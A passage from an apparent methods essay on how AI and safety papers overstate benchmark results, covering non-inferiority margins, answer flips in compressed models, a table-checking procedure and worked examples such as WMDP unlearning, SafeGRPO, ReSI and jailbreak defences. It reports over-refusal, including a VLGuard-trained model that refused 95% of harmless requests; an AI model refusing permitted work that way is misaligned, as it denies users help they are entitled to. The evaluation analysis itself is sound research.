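Kübler and colleagues take 10% as a typical value of $f$ for compressed models, which are altered to run faster or use less memory. The table shows how many points the 95% interval extends to either side when both scores are near 80%.

| Comparison | HumanEval (164 items) | GSM8K (1,319 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Paired, scores differ on 20% of items | 6.8 | 2.4 |
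| Paired, scores differ on 10% of items | 4.8 | 1.7 |

Pairing makes GSM8K precise enough for a margin of 2 points if few scores change. HumanEval remains too small.

A paired test can be precise enough to reveal losses that authors would otherwise dismiss as noise. When Kübler and colleagues compressed part of the working memory of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several datasets. The drop looks like chance if the scores are treated as independent, but the paired test gives a p-value of about 0.00002. However, their test is designed to detect a drop, so a non-significant result is not evidence that nothing was lost.

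Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many items a test needs for a given margin:

$$n = f\left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.64 limits the chance of a false claim to 5%, and the 0.84 gives a non-inferiority test 80% power when training has not changed the model's true accuracy. A no-loss claim needs this kind of test. Singh presents the formula as one for equivalence, but it gives an equivalence test only about 60% power, because the result has to clear a limit on both sides.

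With $f$ at 10% and a margin of 2 points, the formula requires about 1,550 items, more than nine times as many as HumanEval has. Singh also measured $f$ in public records of compressed models. At the median value for GSM8K, 7.7%, the test needs 1,184 items, slightly fewer than GSM8K has. At the upper quartile it needs 3,068, more than twice what GSM8K has. GPQA needs 749 items at its median, but GPQA-Diamond, the version PolicyAlign uses, has only 198. MMLU needs 2,164 and has about 14,000.

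Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. A true loss of half the margin does the same, because it is then only half a margin away from the loss the test must rule out. Safety training may change more answers than compression does, and authors would then need more items than Singh's figures suggest. They can check this by measuring $f$ on their own models.

Even a narrow interval describes only one trained model. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares designs for language models built from many specialized parts, retrained one design with a different seed. The prediction error changed by 0.013, a statistically significant difference and more than half of the paper's strictest equivalence margin of 0.02. A claim that a training method preserves ability therefore needs several training runs as well as enough test items.

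### Gains that cancel losses

To show that no other ability was lost, many papers report an average score over general benchmarks. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* uses such an average to measure the alignment tax, which it also calls forgetting. Suppose a model gains 6 points in mathematics, loses 6 in coding and stays level on three other benchmarks. Its average is unchanged, so its measured forgetting is zero, even though it is now worse for someone who uses it to write code.

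The same paper's appendix contains a milder real case. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to be more helpful, using examples chosen by NICE, an earlier selection method. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and ARC-Challenge consists of science questions.

| | MMLU | IFEval | ARC-Challenge | HumanEval | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 73.49 | 76.37 | 89.51 | 84.15 | 84.08 | 81.52 |
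| After | 73.86 | 72.85 | 89.42 | 79.27 | 87.49 | 80.58 |
| Change | +0.37 | −3.52 | −0.09 | −4.88 | +3.41 | −0.94 |

The mean score fell by less than a point, while coding and instruction-following fell by 3.5 to 5 points and school mathematics rose by 3.4. The coding result is uncertain because it comes from eight problems, and treating the scores as independent gives an interval for the change of about −13 to +3 points. Reporting that interval would show readers that a large coding loss is possible, which they can't tell from the mean alone.

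Because every benchmark has equal weight, a few items on a small benchmark can also move the mean. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model for harmlessness with their own selection method, forgetting was 0.13 points. Four of the five scores fell slightly, while HumanEval rose by 1.22 points, or two problems. Without that gain, forgetting would have been 0.38 points, still the lowest of the methods compared.

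Authors who claim no loss on any tested benchmark should apply the margin to each one. They don't need to correct for multiple comparisons because every benchmark has to pass, as in an intersection-union test. Testing the mean score across benchmarks is enough only if they claim no loss on average.

### The same score from different answers

A model can also lose some correct answers on a benchmark and gain others, so that its accuracy barely changes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted these "flips", from right to wrong or wrong to right, in quantized models. Such models store their weights with fewer digits to save memory. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme had a negligible number of flips. Including changes from one wrong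 answer to another would raise the count by a further 20 to 40%.

The two kinds of flip balance even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by how strongly the model prefers its chosen answer. Compression adds small errors to the probabilities, and these errors change an answer only when the top two options are close. The top two are closer, on average, when the model is wrong. In one 70-billion-parameter model, 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

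Suppose, with similar rates, that a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. Compression turns 25 of the right answers wrong. It also changes 65 of the wrong answers, and about 40% of those, or 26, become right. The score rises by one question, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons from public test records, each comparing a compressed model with its original on one task. The median share of flipped answers was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but some answers still flipped in 128 of them. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

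Some flips would occur without any change to the model. Kübler and colleagues point out that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, or when the computer processes a question alongside different questions, because rounding errors accumulate. A flip count therefore needs a control that runs the unmodified model on the test twice. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that does this and reports only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and similar changes.

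Flips are not specific to compression. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted them in almost 30 combinations of model and later training, on 12 benchmarks. They kept the two directions separate and subtracted the flips they would expect from guessing. For a test with $k$ options and accuracies $a$ before and $a'$ after, the expected share of right-to-wrong flips is

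$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this is 3%. The correction assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options and independently each time. A trained model may well repeat its original guesses, in which case the formula subtracts too much.

Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research would suggest, which is fairly reassuring. But teaching models to follow instructions mainly improved mathematics, while forgetting was highest in questions about culture and knowledge. An average over all subjects would combine these gains and losses. The study covered ordinary instruction and reasoning training, so its figures may not carry over to safety training.

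Some of these flips may also be temporary. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested models repeatedly during training and found that, for up to 25% of a benchmark's questions, a model answered correctly at some point but incorrectly at the end. The answers to many questions alternated between right and wrong. A single flip is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a piece of knowledge.

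How much flips matter depends on the claim. They don't refute "accuracy did not fall", which is about the total. For school mathematics, that total may be all a user needs, since one problem is much like another. Harmon and colleagues argue that facts are different, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Compressed models are held to a stricter standard because they are meant to behave like the original, and Dutta and colleagues found that those with many flips wrote noticeably worse free-form answers. An alignment paper that says general abilities are "unchanged" makes a similarly strict claim and needs to report flips in both directions.

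### Abilities that nobody tested

Even a perfect result on five benchmarks shows only that the model kept the abilities those benchmarks measure. In a safety paper, the most obvious test that could be missing is whether the model refuses harmless requests. As Fraser and colleagues note, a model that refused everything would be useless but would have a perfect score on any safety benchmark.

Knowledge tests are a poor check for excessive refusal, because exam questions seldom look harmful. *Beyond Creed* (2026), for example, uses small differences on MMLU and ARC-Challenge to rule out excessive refusal by its safest model. A model could answer every exam question as before and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process.

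XSTest measures wrongful refusals directly, using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) used it to test a safety method called SafeInfer. The wrongful refusal rate rose from 17.83% to 20.09% on Llama-2 and stayed at 5.22% on Mistral. XSTest has only a few hundred prompts, so the rise on Llama-2 could be due to chance, and the test could have missed a real rise on Mistral.

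Benchmarks in English also give little evidence about ability in other languages. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, altered models' internal activity to change how often the models used software tools harmfully, and tested the effect on safety in several languages. They tested ordinary tool use only in English, and acknowledge that they did not measure whether ability was preserved in the other languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a reason to measure it. After training on harmless data, models' compliance with harmful requests varied widely even when their general ability was stable. In two-thirds of cases, compliance rose more when tested in the language of the training data than in English.

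Benchmarks of short questions can also miss losses on long tasks, where small losses accumulate. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model succeeds at each with a probability of 99.5%, and one mistake makes the whole task fail. The model completes the task 61% of the time. If training lowers the success rate per step to 99%, a drop well within any usual margin, the model completes the task only 37% of the time. Real agents can sometimes correct their mistakes, which would reduce the effect, but a benchmark of short questions can't show by how much.

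Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident is well calibrated. If training makes it 99% confident in the same answers, its accuracy stays the same, but users can no longer tell which answers to check.

Authors can't test everything a language model does, but they can avoid over-general claims by naming the abilities they tested and by choosing some that their method is likely to damage. For a method that teaches refusal, those would include answering harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

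### An audit of compression claims

Singh checked how often published claims of equivalence meet these standards. The audit covers compression, where developers often say a smaller model performs as well as the original. Singh collected 17 claims from seven method papers, seven official model pages or blog posts, and three software vendors' documents. Singh set the rules before analysing the claims, and excluded one because its recorded quotation did not appear in the source, leaving 16.

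| Finding | Sources (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Declared a margin in advance | 0 |
| Gave a number, but only a measured result | 6 |
| Used words such as "negligible", with no number | 10 |
| Released item-by-item results for the tasks in the claim | 0 |
| Reported too little, or the wrong kind of score, for a numerical check | 5 |

Three sources released item-by-item results, but for other tasks. Singh could not check five sources numerically. Four of them left out essential information, such as the number of items or the original model's score, or showed their main evidence only as a chart. The fifth made its claim about a score for image captions, which are not simply right or wrong.

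The evaluations were better than this reporting suggests. When Singh applied a margin of 2 points to the 11 remaining claims, ten had enough items. The other, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 of the 2,010 items Singh estimated it needed, and it would have passed with a slightly lower rate of flips. Singh does not call any of the claims false.

The favourable result needs some caution because none of the sources reported a flip rate, so Singh estimated each one from other models. Singh also counted all of a source's items together, so an evaluation could pass even if each benchmark in it was too small. The sources claimed equivalence, and showing that with 80% power would take about 39% more items than Singh's formula gives, so some of the ten might fail. An earlier version of the audit reported four undersized evaluations, but Singh withdrew that count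 after finding that it treated each source's largest reported difference as a margin.

The results are less favourable on individual benchmarks. Of Singh's 1,707 public comparisons, 69% of those for older models and 78% of those for newer ones were inconclusive, meaning the data could neither establish equivalence within 2 points nor detect a difference. Many of these comparisons cover a single subject with few questions.

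Singh warns that 16 sources are not a representative sample even of compression research, and the audit includes no alignment papers. Alignment authors make similar claims based on many of the same benchmarks, so a similar result for their papers would not be surprising, but this audit can't establish it.

Some safety researchers set limits in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* states its 2-point margin and explains the choice. In preliminary tests, Bonás and colleagues rejected any setting that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool tasks by more than 5 points. But their rule applies only to the measured drop, so a setting with a drop of 4.9 points would pass even if the confidence interval extended to a drop of 8 points. That setting would fail a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, which requires the whole interval to stay within the margin.

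### Choosing a margin

One objection is that any margin is arbitrary, since statistics can't determine whether the limit should be 1, 2 or 3 points, and authors might choose one they expect to meet. The choice can decide whether two model designs count as equivalent. When *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared ten pairs of designs, five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in prediction error, and all ten were equivalent at 0.03 and 0.05.

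Authors who report "no significant drop" without choosing a margin still tolerate some loss. The size of their benchmark determines how much, which is no less arbitrary than choosing a margin, and readers don't see the amount. With 164 items and unpaired scores, a drop has to reach almost 9 points to be significant, and most reviewers would find a stated margin that large absurd.

A margin can also have a practical basis. Krishnamachari suggests tying it to a requirement of the application or to the known noise in the measurement. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses 2 points, on the grounds that this is the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. It also reports results for margins of 1, 3 and 5 points, so readers who disagree can use another.

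Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, avoids choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one that the data support. The study tested whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computations. It found no such ability and put an upper limit of 0.15 percentage points on any advantage over guessing. For a no-loss claim, the corresponding figure is

$$\delta_{\min} = 1.64 \times SE - \hat{\Delta}$$

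where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the observed change. This is the largest loss still compatible with the data, taken from the lower end of a 90% interval. The table applies it to the new method in the invented paper, treating the scores as independent.

| Benchmark | Observed change | Tightest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (2,000 items) | +0.5 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics (500 items) | −2.6 | 7.2 |
| Coding (164 items) | +1.8 | 7.0 |

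Even though the coding score rose, the paper's evidence supports only the claim that any loss is below about 2 points in knowledge and about 7 in mathematics and coding. A paired comparison would probably lower these limits.

Ferrara's approach leaves authors nothing to adjust, and readers can compare the result with whatever loss they would accept. But authors can still call the number negligible after seeing it. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) addresses this by reporting both a margin set in advance and the margin the results supported. The paper tests whether a cheaper system for generating workflows matches stronger models to within 5 points. The system matched GPT-5.2 within that margin but matched Claude Opus 4.6 only within 7 points, so the paper claims "near-parity" with Opus instead of a match.

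## Checking an abstract against the paper's own tables

A reviewer can find many over-general claims without rerunning any experiments, because authors often print the exceptions in their own tables. The following procedure needs only the paper and a calculator:

1. Copy the claim word for word and note where it appears, since the introduction or conclusion may word it differently.
2. Mark the four parts of its scope: the quantifier, the range, the comparison class and the implied effect size.
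3. List every table cell within that range, including cells in the appendix.
4. Count the wins, ties and losses. For a no-loss claim, count the scores that rose, stayed level and fell.
5. Note any cells that the claim needs but the paper lacks.
6. Put a 95% interval on each difference. If the authors give no standard errors, calculate them from the number of items.
7. Choose a verdict from the table below.

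| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | Every cell in the range fits the claim as worded |
| Supported on average only | The mean fits the claim, but some cells do not |
| Contradicted | The mean goes the other way, or a cell is a clear exception to a claim that allows none |
| Not testable | The deciding cells are missing, or their intervals are too wide |

A reviewer who looks at the results before marking the range may unknowingly set the range to fit those results.

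The intervals matter more for some wordings than for others. "Scored highest on all five benchmarks" describes the printed scores, so one lower score contradicts it. If the abstract says that a method "is better on all five benchmarks", the claim is about the method itself, and a slightly lower score that chance could explain leaves it undecided. A no-loss claim is supported only if the interval excludes any loss larger than the margin. If the verdict on a sentence differs between models or subjects, the reviewer should report each one.

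### A worked example from 2024

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They also proposed an unlearning method, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. They first called it CUT, then renamed it RMU after revising it. The models they used are now old, but the paper has enough detail for every step of the check.

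In the abstract of the current version, from November 2026, Li and colleagues write that RMU lowers scores on WMDP while "maintaining general capabilities in areas such as biology and computer science". The claim has no explicit quantifier. It covers biology and computer science by name and other areas by implication, and it isn't limited to particular models. "Maintaining" implies that any loss relative to the unmodified model is too small to matter.

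The main results give overall MMLU accuracy and a rating on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, for each of three models. An appendix table, which uses the method's older name, CUT, gives accuracy on four individual MMLU subjects for two of the models. Parts of the appendix evidently come from an earlier version, because they list 4,157 WMDP questions while the abstract gives 3,668. A reviewer should therefore not compare scores across the two versions' tables.

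The next table shows the CUT results. The intervals assume that the scores before and after unlearning are independent, and they use the number of questions in MMLU's public test set. The printed percentages are consistent with those question counts. In college biology, for example, 65.3% is 94 correct answers out of 144, and 64.6% is 93.

| Subject | Questions | Zephyr-7B | Change (95% interval) | Yi-34B | Change (95% interval) |
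|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 14,042 | 58.5 → 57.0 | −1.5 (−2.7 to −0.3) | 72.9 → 69.0 | −3.9 (−5.0 to −2.8) |
| College biology | 144 | 65.3 → 64.6 | −0.7 (−11.7 to +10.3) | 88.2 → 81.9 | −6.3 (−14.5 to +2.0) |
| College computer science | 100 | 50.0 → 47.0 | −3.0 (−16.8 to +10.8) | 67.0 → 52.0 | −15.0 (−28.4 to −1.6) |
| Computer security | 100 | 63.0 → 50.0 | −13.0 (−26.6 to +0.6) | 84.0 → 46.0 | −38.0 (−50.1 to −25.9) |
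| Virology | 166 | 52.4 → 22.9 | −29.5 (−39.4 to −19.6) | 56.6 → 27.7 | −28.9 (−39.1 to −18.8) |

All ten scores fell. So did the MT-Bench ratings, from 7.33 to 7.20 on Zephyr and from 7.65 to 7.11 on Yi.

The table leaves out two relevant MMLU subjects, high-school biology and high-school computer science, and has no results for Mixtral, the third model. The paper's only general tests are MMLU and MT-Bench, so "computer science" here mostly means answering exam questions. The paper has no benchmark for writing code.

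On Zephyr, the college biology score fell by only one question, but the confidence interval includes a loss of almost 12 points, so this result doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge of biology. The 13-point drop in computer security just misses significance when the scores are treated as independent, though a paired test would find it significant if roughly 40 or fewer of the 100 answers had switched between right and wrong. Virology scores clearly fell for both models, to near the 25% expected from guessing.

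Zephyr's average MMLU score shows little of the loss in virology. If every question counts equally, a fall of 1.5 points means about 210 fewer correct answers. Virology accounts for 49 of those, though it supplies about 1% of the questions. Scores in the 53 subjects not in the table fell by about one point on average.

If a reader accepts a loss of up to about 2.5 points as "maintaining", the table therefore supports the claim for Zephyr, but only on average. Zephyr's intervals for college biology and college computer science are too wide to test the claim on those subjects. For Yi, the table contradicts the claim about computer science, where accuracy fell by 15 points. If "biology" includes virology, the table contradicts the claim for both models.

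RMU seems to do less damage than CUT. In the main results, overall MMLU accuracy fell by 1.0 points on Zephyr, 2.0 on Yi and 1.1 on Mixtral. But Li and colleagues report in the main text that RMU greatly lowers accuracy in virology and computer security, and they write in a caption that the method "unlearns too much". Anyone who reads past the abstract will easily find these exceptions.

They explain these losses by how the method works. Let $h(t)$ be the model's internal activations at one layer for a token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ the activations of the original model. RMU adjusts the weights to reduce

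$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous text}}\,\|h(t) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary text}}\,\|h(t) - h_0(t)\|^2$$

where $u$ is a fixed random vector, $c$ sets its size and $\alpha$ is a weight. Reducing the first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless direction, so later layers can't use them. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

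The ordinary text came from Wikipedia and covered all kinds of subjects. Nothing in it distinguishes the textbook virology that the model should keep from the dangerous virology that it should lose. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing for this purpose, but found that the method worked better with unrelated text, because related text retaught the model some of the hazardous knowledge. They released the unused texts and encouraged other researchers to find a way to use them.

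Another experiment in the appendix supports this explanation. When the researchers used RMU to remove international and professional law, accuracy in jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, while overall MMLU accuracy fell by only 4.1 points. Removing physics did less harm to related subjects. Accuracy in two mathematics subjects fell from 34.6% to 29.2%. RMU therefore seems to reduce accuracy in related subjects generally, though the size of the loss depends on the topic.

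An accurate abstract could have said that overall MMLU accuracy fell by one to two points, with much larger losses in virology and computer security. That sentence would have been about as long as the original.

Other researchers later tested the method on new models. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) evaluated RMU and a competing method, LLMU, mainly by prompting the models and scoring their answers. They report drops of more than 5% on both MMLU and MT-Bench in every case except the one from the original paper, in which RMU removed the WMDP topics from Zephyr. For that case they used the model Li and colleagues had released, whose perplexity on ordinary web text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 7.90 to 8.49. The re-evaluation therefore supports the original result for Zephyr's average scores but casts doubt on whether it extends to other models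 and topics.

Part of the damage on other models may come from how Doshi and Stickland chose their settings. They stopped searching once a model scored below 20% on the unlearned topic, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. Llama 3 started at 65.1% on MMLU, so a version that had lost 15 points would pass, even if a longer search could have found a better one. They also warn that results varied considerably between checkpoints of the same training run.

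More damagingly, they found that after further training on unrelated web text, the RMU version of Zephyr scored 65.7% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 66.3% before unlearning. The abstract's statement that RMU reduces performance on WMDP is still true, but it does not show that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues had already reported that further training on cybersecurity text could restore what CUT removed.

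### Four recent papers

The four papers in this part are from late 2025 and 2026. Each makes a superiority claim, a no-loss claim or both, some more carefully worded than others. The papers were hand-picked, so they can't show how common any verdict is. A mismatch between a sentence and a table also doesn't show why the authors chose the sentence.

#### SafeGRPO

In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train models that take both images and text. They reward a model for correctly judging whether the image, the text and the two together are safe, and then for refusing or answering accordingly. They write in the results section that the method "consistently achieves the strongest safety performance across different benchmarks and model scales".

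The paper's table supports this claim as worded. The researchers compared their method with three others on two models and five benchmarks, including one that measures wrongful refusals. Their method scored better in all 30 comparisons and beat the unmodified model on every benchmark. Few papers make such a broad claim and have no exceptions in the table.

The evidence is less conclusive about the methods themselves, because the table has no error bars and some leads are small. On the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, the method lowered wrongful refusals from 21% to 20%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, in which case the difference would be three prompts. Both models belong to the Qwen3-VL family, so "different model scales" is accurate, but "different models" would have overstated the evidence.

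The abstract also includes the claim "without sacrificing general capabilities". On five general benchmarks, the average rose from 76.27 to 78.10 on the smaller model and from 77.98 to 78.75 on the larger one. Eight of the ten individual scores rose. The other two fell, by 0.3 points on POPE, which tests whether a model sees objects that aren't there, and by 0.8 points on IconQA, which asks about diagrams.

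The average result therefore supports the no-loss claim, and neither exception is large enough to contradict it. But the IconQA scores seem to come from 1,000 questions, and if so, the data are still compatible with a loss of about 3 points. All five benchmarks involve images, so they give little evidence about tasks such as writing code or following long text instructions.

Reviewers should also check the baselines in the same table. After training with a competing method, VLGuard, the larger model's score on ScienceQA fell from 91.92 to 5.60, far below what guessing would score on this multiple-choice test. Rong and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the model no longer answering in the required format. The model also refused 95% of the harmless requests on the refusal benchmark. Its ScienceQA score is therefore good evidence that it was unusable in this test, but weak evidence that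 it had lost its knowledge of science.

#### ReSI

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated loop to make a model safer. In each round, the system attacks the model in several ways, trains new versions on the attacks that succeeded, and keeps the safest version that passes a check on instruction-following and wrongful refusals. According to the abstract, *ReSI* outperforms other alignment methods on "nearly all safety evaluations while largely preserving general capabilities".

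The first half of the claim holds as worded. The paper's table compares ReSI with two methods, A3 and MAGIC, on four models and four safety benchmarks. ReSI does better in 26 comparisons, ties in one and does worse in one. In the one it loses, its attack success rate is 0.45%, compared with 0.40% for MAGIC, which is probably a difference of one prompt in 2,000. Four cells are missing because the researchers could not train the Safin model with MAGIC, as they explain under the table.

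The second half needs more care. The next table gives the change in each model's score in percentage points. For XSTest, a positive number means the model answered more of the harmless requests.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval, whole prompts | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +3.0 | −0.8 | −2.2 | +2.8 |
| Ministral | −5.1 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek | +1.0 | −0.9 | −3.3 | +2.0 |
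| Safin | +1.5 | +2.3 | −1.3 | −2.8 |

Ten of the 16 scores fell, but most of the changes are small and "largely" allows for exceptions, so the claim is supported on average. The clearest exception is Ministral, which got worse on all four tests. Zheng and colleagues mention its larger losses when they discuss the results.

Reading down the IFEval column reveals a loss that is easy to miss in single cells. Scores on this test of instruction-following fell on all four models, by an average of 2.4 points. The test has only 541 prompts, and if the scores are independent, chance could explain the falls for Qwen, Ministral and Safin, though not quite the one for DeepSeek. Under the same assumption, the interval for the average change runs from −4.4 to −0.4, so ReSI probably weakens instruction-following slightly. The system checks for this before it accepts a new version, but the check allows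 a fixed tolerance below the original model's score, so small losses can pass.

The abstract also claims that models trained with ReSI match or exceed leading models from other developers on safety. This is clearly true on X-Teaming, which attacks a model over several turns of conversation. Attacks succeeded 17% to 43% of the time against the four ReSI models, compared with 57% to 85% against the four leading models. For the full set of benchmarks, the main text says only that the success rates fall "within or below" the range of the leading models. A model within that range could still be less safe than three of the four, so "matches or exceeds" is a generous description of those results.

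#### *Alignment Pretraining*

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether documents about AI in a model's first stage of training affect its later behavior. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, adding artificial documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

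The introduction calls the method's safety tax "minimal" and reports it as a loss of at most 4 points of average accuracy over seven general benchmarks. Giving the number is good practice because it lets readers judge for themselves, and many would not call this loss minimal. It is up to twice the 2-point margin that *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses, and a 4-point average loss over seven benchmarks could mean 4 points on each or 28 points on one. The average supports a claim of modest loss, which might well be worth accepting for the improvement in alignment, but it doesn't support a claim of no loss.

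The paper's tables support its main safety result. According to the abstract, adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The scenarios behind those figures came from the same articles as the added documents, which might have made the test too easy. But on scenarios from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. The error bars cover variation in prompt wording but not across repeated training runs, each of which would have taken about 20,000 GPU hours.

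The paper's tables give less support to a shorter sentence in the abstract, which says that the effects of both kinds of document "are dampened, but persist through post-training", the later stage that teaches a model to be a helpful assistant. The tables support this claim for documents about good behaviour. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

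For documents about bad behaviour, the main experiment contradicts the abstract's claim that the effects persist. Before post-training, these documents raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the article scenarios and had no effect on the textbook ones. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the ordinary model. The researchers report this reversal in the main text and mention other ways of adding the documents that did cause lasting increases in misalignment. The claim would be accurate if it named the conditions under which each effect persisted.

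#### TERM

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defends a model against jailbreaks while it writes its answer, without retraining it. The method measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text. If the attention becomes more diffuse than it was at the end of the prompt, the method weakens or reverses part of the computation in one layer.

One paper compares a jailbreak defence with seven others, using seven kinds of attack and three main models. Its introduction claims "stronger average jailbreak defense" than all the others on all three models, but the list of contributions that follows omits the word "average". The claim about averages needs 21 comparisons, one for each competing defence on each model. Without that word, a reader could expect the defence to do better against every attack, which would take 147 comparisons. The averages can support only the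 narrower claim.

The defence stopped an average of 97.00% of attacks on one model and 98.43% on another. If the seven kinds of attack have equal weight, it must have stopped at least 79% of every kind on the first model and 89% on the second, because otherwise the averages would be lower even with perfect scores on the other six. That rules out a disastrous failure against any of the seven, but a competing defence could still have done better against some of them.

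### Checking claims by machine

Running the whole procedure on every claim in a paper would take much of a reviewer's time, so researchers have tried to automate it.

James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built *RIGOURATE*, a system that scores how far a claim goes beyond the evidence in the same paper. They collected 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS and their reviews. Eight language models identified the authors' own claims in the abstracts and introductions by majority vote, 10,641 in all, then looked for the passages, figures and tables that supported each one. The models scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then again with each review. James and colleagues used the results to train one model that retrieves evidence and another that predicts the score and briefly explains it.

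Seeing a review made the models slightly stricter. It raised 51% of the scores and lowered 33%, but the average rise was 0.028. This suggests that the models found most of the same problems without help, or that the reviews rarely commented on the claim in question.

To check the scores, two evaluators with PhD-level knowledge of the field each rated 30 claims. Krippendorff's alpha between the automatic scores and the human ratings was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. James and colleagues call this substantial, but Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667. An estimate from 30 claims is also imprecise. The system therefore seems good enough to suggest which claims a reviewer should check first, but not to decide whether a claim is acceptable.

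The choice of papers also limits the result. The researchers kept only papers that every reviewer had given the same overall score, to reduce the effect of individual opinions. These papers are probably easier to judge than papers whose reviewers disagreed. The researchers also counted claims as overstated when the paper gave too little detail about its methods, so their definition covers more than over-general claims.

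Claims about every benchmark are particularly hard to check with this approach. The models read the paper in pieces of less than about 1,000 tokens and looked for evidence that supports the claim. To check the word "all", a reviewer needs a complete list of the relevant table cells, including any that contradict the claim. A single score doesn't provide this, though the short reason given with it may help.

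Checking the tables is useful even for a paper about overstatement. James and colleagues list training, development and test claims that add up to 10,568, which is 73 fewer than the total they report. Their abstract is accurate either way because they use the more modest wording "over 10K".

How someone asks a language model to check a claim may matter as much as which model they use. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six leading systems whether research questions had already been studied. The systems often described a paper as almost answering a question when the paper left several key parts unanswered. On 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers, 34 of 43 descriptions of a paper as almost answering the question were wrong.

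The models recognized most of these mistakes when they had to check each paper separately, with the full text where available. On a larger set of constructed questions, three of the models rejected 120 of their 138 wrong descriptions and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. The two groups were not equally hard to judge, because the wrong descriptions came from questions that differed from the published work in several ways or belonged to a distant field, while the correct ones came from questions that differed in only one way.

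Zyskind studied descriptions of earlier research, so the result may not carry over to abstracts and tables. If it does, a reviewer should give a model one claim and the full paper and ask for every table cell that bears on the claim, rather than ask whether the paper overclaims. The reviewer can then check those cells against the table, and ordinary software can count the wins and calculate the intervals.

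Even a fairly accurate checker would raise many false alarms if most claims were sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong and a model performs as well as in Zyskind's larger test. It would flag about 87 of the wrong claims and 55 of the 900 correct ones, so almost four in ten flags would be mistaken. A reviewer who passed the flags on without checking the tables would wrongly accuse many authors of errors.

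## How common overstatement is and what encourages it

Researchers have complained about overstatement in AI for about fifty years. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) cites Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticized the field for giving programs suggestive names and mixing speculation with technical claims. It also cites Armstrong and colleagues, who found in 2009 that papers on information retrieval, the technology behind search engines, tended to compare new methods with the same weak baselines. As a result, a long series of reported improvements produced little overall progress.

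Lipton and Steinhardt describe four habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change produced a gain, using mathematics to impress, and choosing words that imply more than was shown. One of their examples of the second habit is a series of new language model designs. When Melis and colleagues tuned every design equally well, the best was the LSTM, which had hardly changed since 1997. Lipton and Steinhardt took many of their examples from well-known papers, but they did not count how common the habits were. They thought the habits were spreading but labelled that view speculation.

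### What researchers have counted

In *Position*, Oh searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six conferences for "state-of-the-art" and its variants. The table shows the percentage of abstracts that contained the phrase.

| Conference | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | 22 | 21 | 23 |
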